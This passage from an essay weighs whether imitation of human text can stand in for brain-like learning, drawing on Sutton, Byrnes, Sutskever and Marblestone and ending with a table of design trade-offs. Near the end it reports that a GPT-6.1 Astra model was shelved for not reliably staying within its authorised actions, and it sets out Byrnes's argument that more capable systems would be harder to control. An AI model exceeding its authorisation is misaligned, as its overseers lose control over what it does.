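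Results on open-ended research are more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

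Learning efficiency is harder to compare. In the BabyLM challenge, ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar with far less text, but it reread that text hundreds of times. Byrnes compares the roughly 30 hours a person needs to learn to drive with the 15 years and $5 billion that dozens of experts spent teaching a machine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the person has already spent years learning to see and move. Still, the gap is large enough that some difference in learning ability probably remains.

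### Whether imitation can bypass the brain's specification

Language models may have reached such high scores because they start from what human brains have already produced:

1. Human text records what people worked out using their learning rules, drives and years of experience.
2. A model that predicts this text well has to reproduce much of what they worked out.
3. So it can acquire many human abilities without the machinery that first produced them.

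In his conversation with Sutton, Patel added that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have about ten successes to learn from after 1,000 attempts. If its success rate is one in a trillion, it will almost certainly have none.

Sutton doesn't accept that imitation is a useful starting point. He argues that language models don't model the world, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal that could make one reply better than another. When Patel objected that models are now trained to get mathematics problems right, Sutton agreed that they can have a goal there. But he considers mathematics a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas it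 has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

Sutton also expects language models to repeat a pattern he described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Methods that rely on human knowledge do well at first, then lose to methods that learn from experience and more computation. AlphaZero, for example, improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but speculates that researchers become too attached to it. That attachment would be a reason to expect researchers to make bad decisions, but it wouldn't prove that language models can't be a good foundation.

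Byrnes makes a different objection in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He thinks imitation accounts for most of what language models can do and keeps them from figuring out things people don't already know. Groups of humans invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy from nothing. He argues that billions of today's models couldn't do that in thousands of years, and couldn't even invent a language unless their training data already contained one. His more practical test is whether AI can found a company and build it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

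Recent results in mathematics count against the strongest version of this objection. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If most of the results are correct, a system of this general kind can go beyond what people had written, at least where a computer can check the answer. No such check exists for running a company, and the rejected research papers suggest that open-ended work is still harder.

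Byrnes's test of inventing language from nothing is less relevant to AI companies, because they can train their models on human text. Even if he is right that brains have an ability that language models lack, companies could still get most of what they want without it.

### How the three kinds of difficulty trade off

A single answer can reduce one kind of difficulty and increase another. The table gives the most likely effects, though some are little more than guesses.

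| What engineers lack | Finding the design | Paying for training | Giving acceptable aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Hard until someone finds it | Cheaper, if it needs less data | Less time to prepare, but better generalisation may help |
| Architecture | Gradual | Expensive, since a search trains many candidates | More warning |
| Rewards, for motives only | Easier, since capability doesn't need them | Little change | Hard |
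| Rewards, for efficient learning too | Slow, with many signals to find | Cheaper once engineers find them | Perhaps easier, if social signals are among them |
| Timing | Fairly easy | Slow if it needs the physical world | Little direct effect |
| Nothing, because imitation is enough | Mostly done | Expensive | Easier at first |

If a new learning rule made training cheap, many companies could soon use it. Sutskever thinks a successful product would at least show rivals that a different approach was possible, even if they couldn't immediately see how it worked. Such rapid adoption would leave little time to work out what goals the systems should have. However, he also suspects that machines are hard to teach human values because they generalise unreliably. If so, the discovery that made AI more capable could also make it easier to give it good aims.

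Byrnes is less hopeful. He thinks language models are fairly obedient because they copy how people respond to instructions, but that this imitation also limits their abilities. A brain-like system wouldn't have that limit, but it would lose this source of obedience. Programmers couldn't solve this by building a system that didn't care about the future, because it would achieve little and a less careful competitor would soon overtake it.

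If Byrnes is right, language models should also become harder to control as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This fits his prediction, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the problem.

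The human reward function could be a useful example of how to give a learner social aims. Sutskever finds it mysterious that evolution could make people care about their standing with others. He considered whether the genome might attach this desire to a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Byrnes's answer to this puzzle is Thought Assessors, and an engineer could try to build something similar.

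To find out how the brain does it, Marblestone wants to map all the connections in a mouse brain, a human steering subsystem and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He estimates that a focused effort would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. He told Patel that the work might matter if transformative AI is about ten years away, as he tends to think, but not if it arrives within a few years. In Asterisk, he concedes that Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough.
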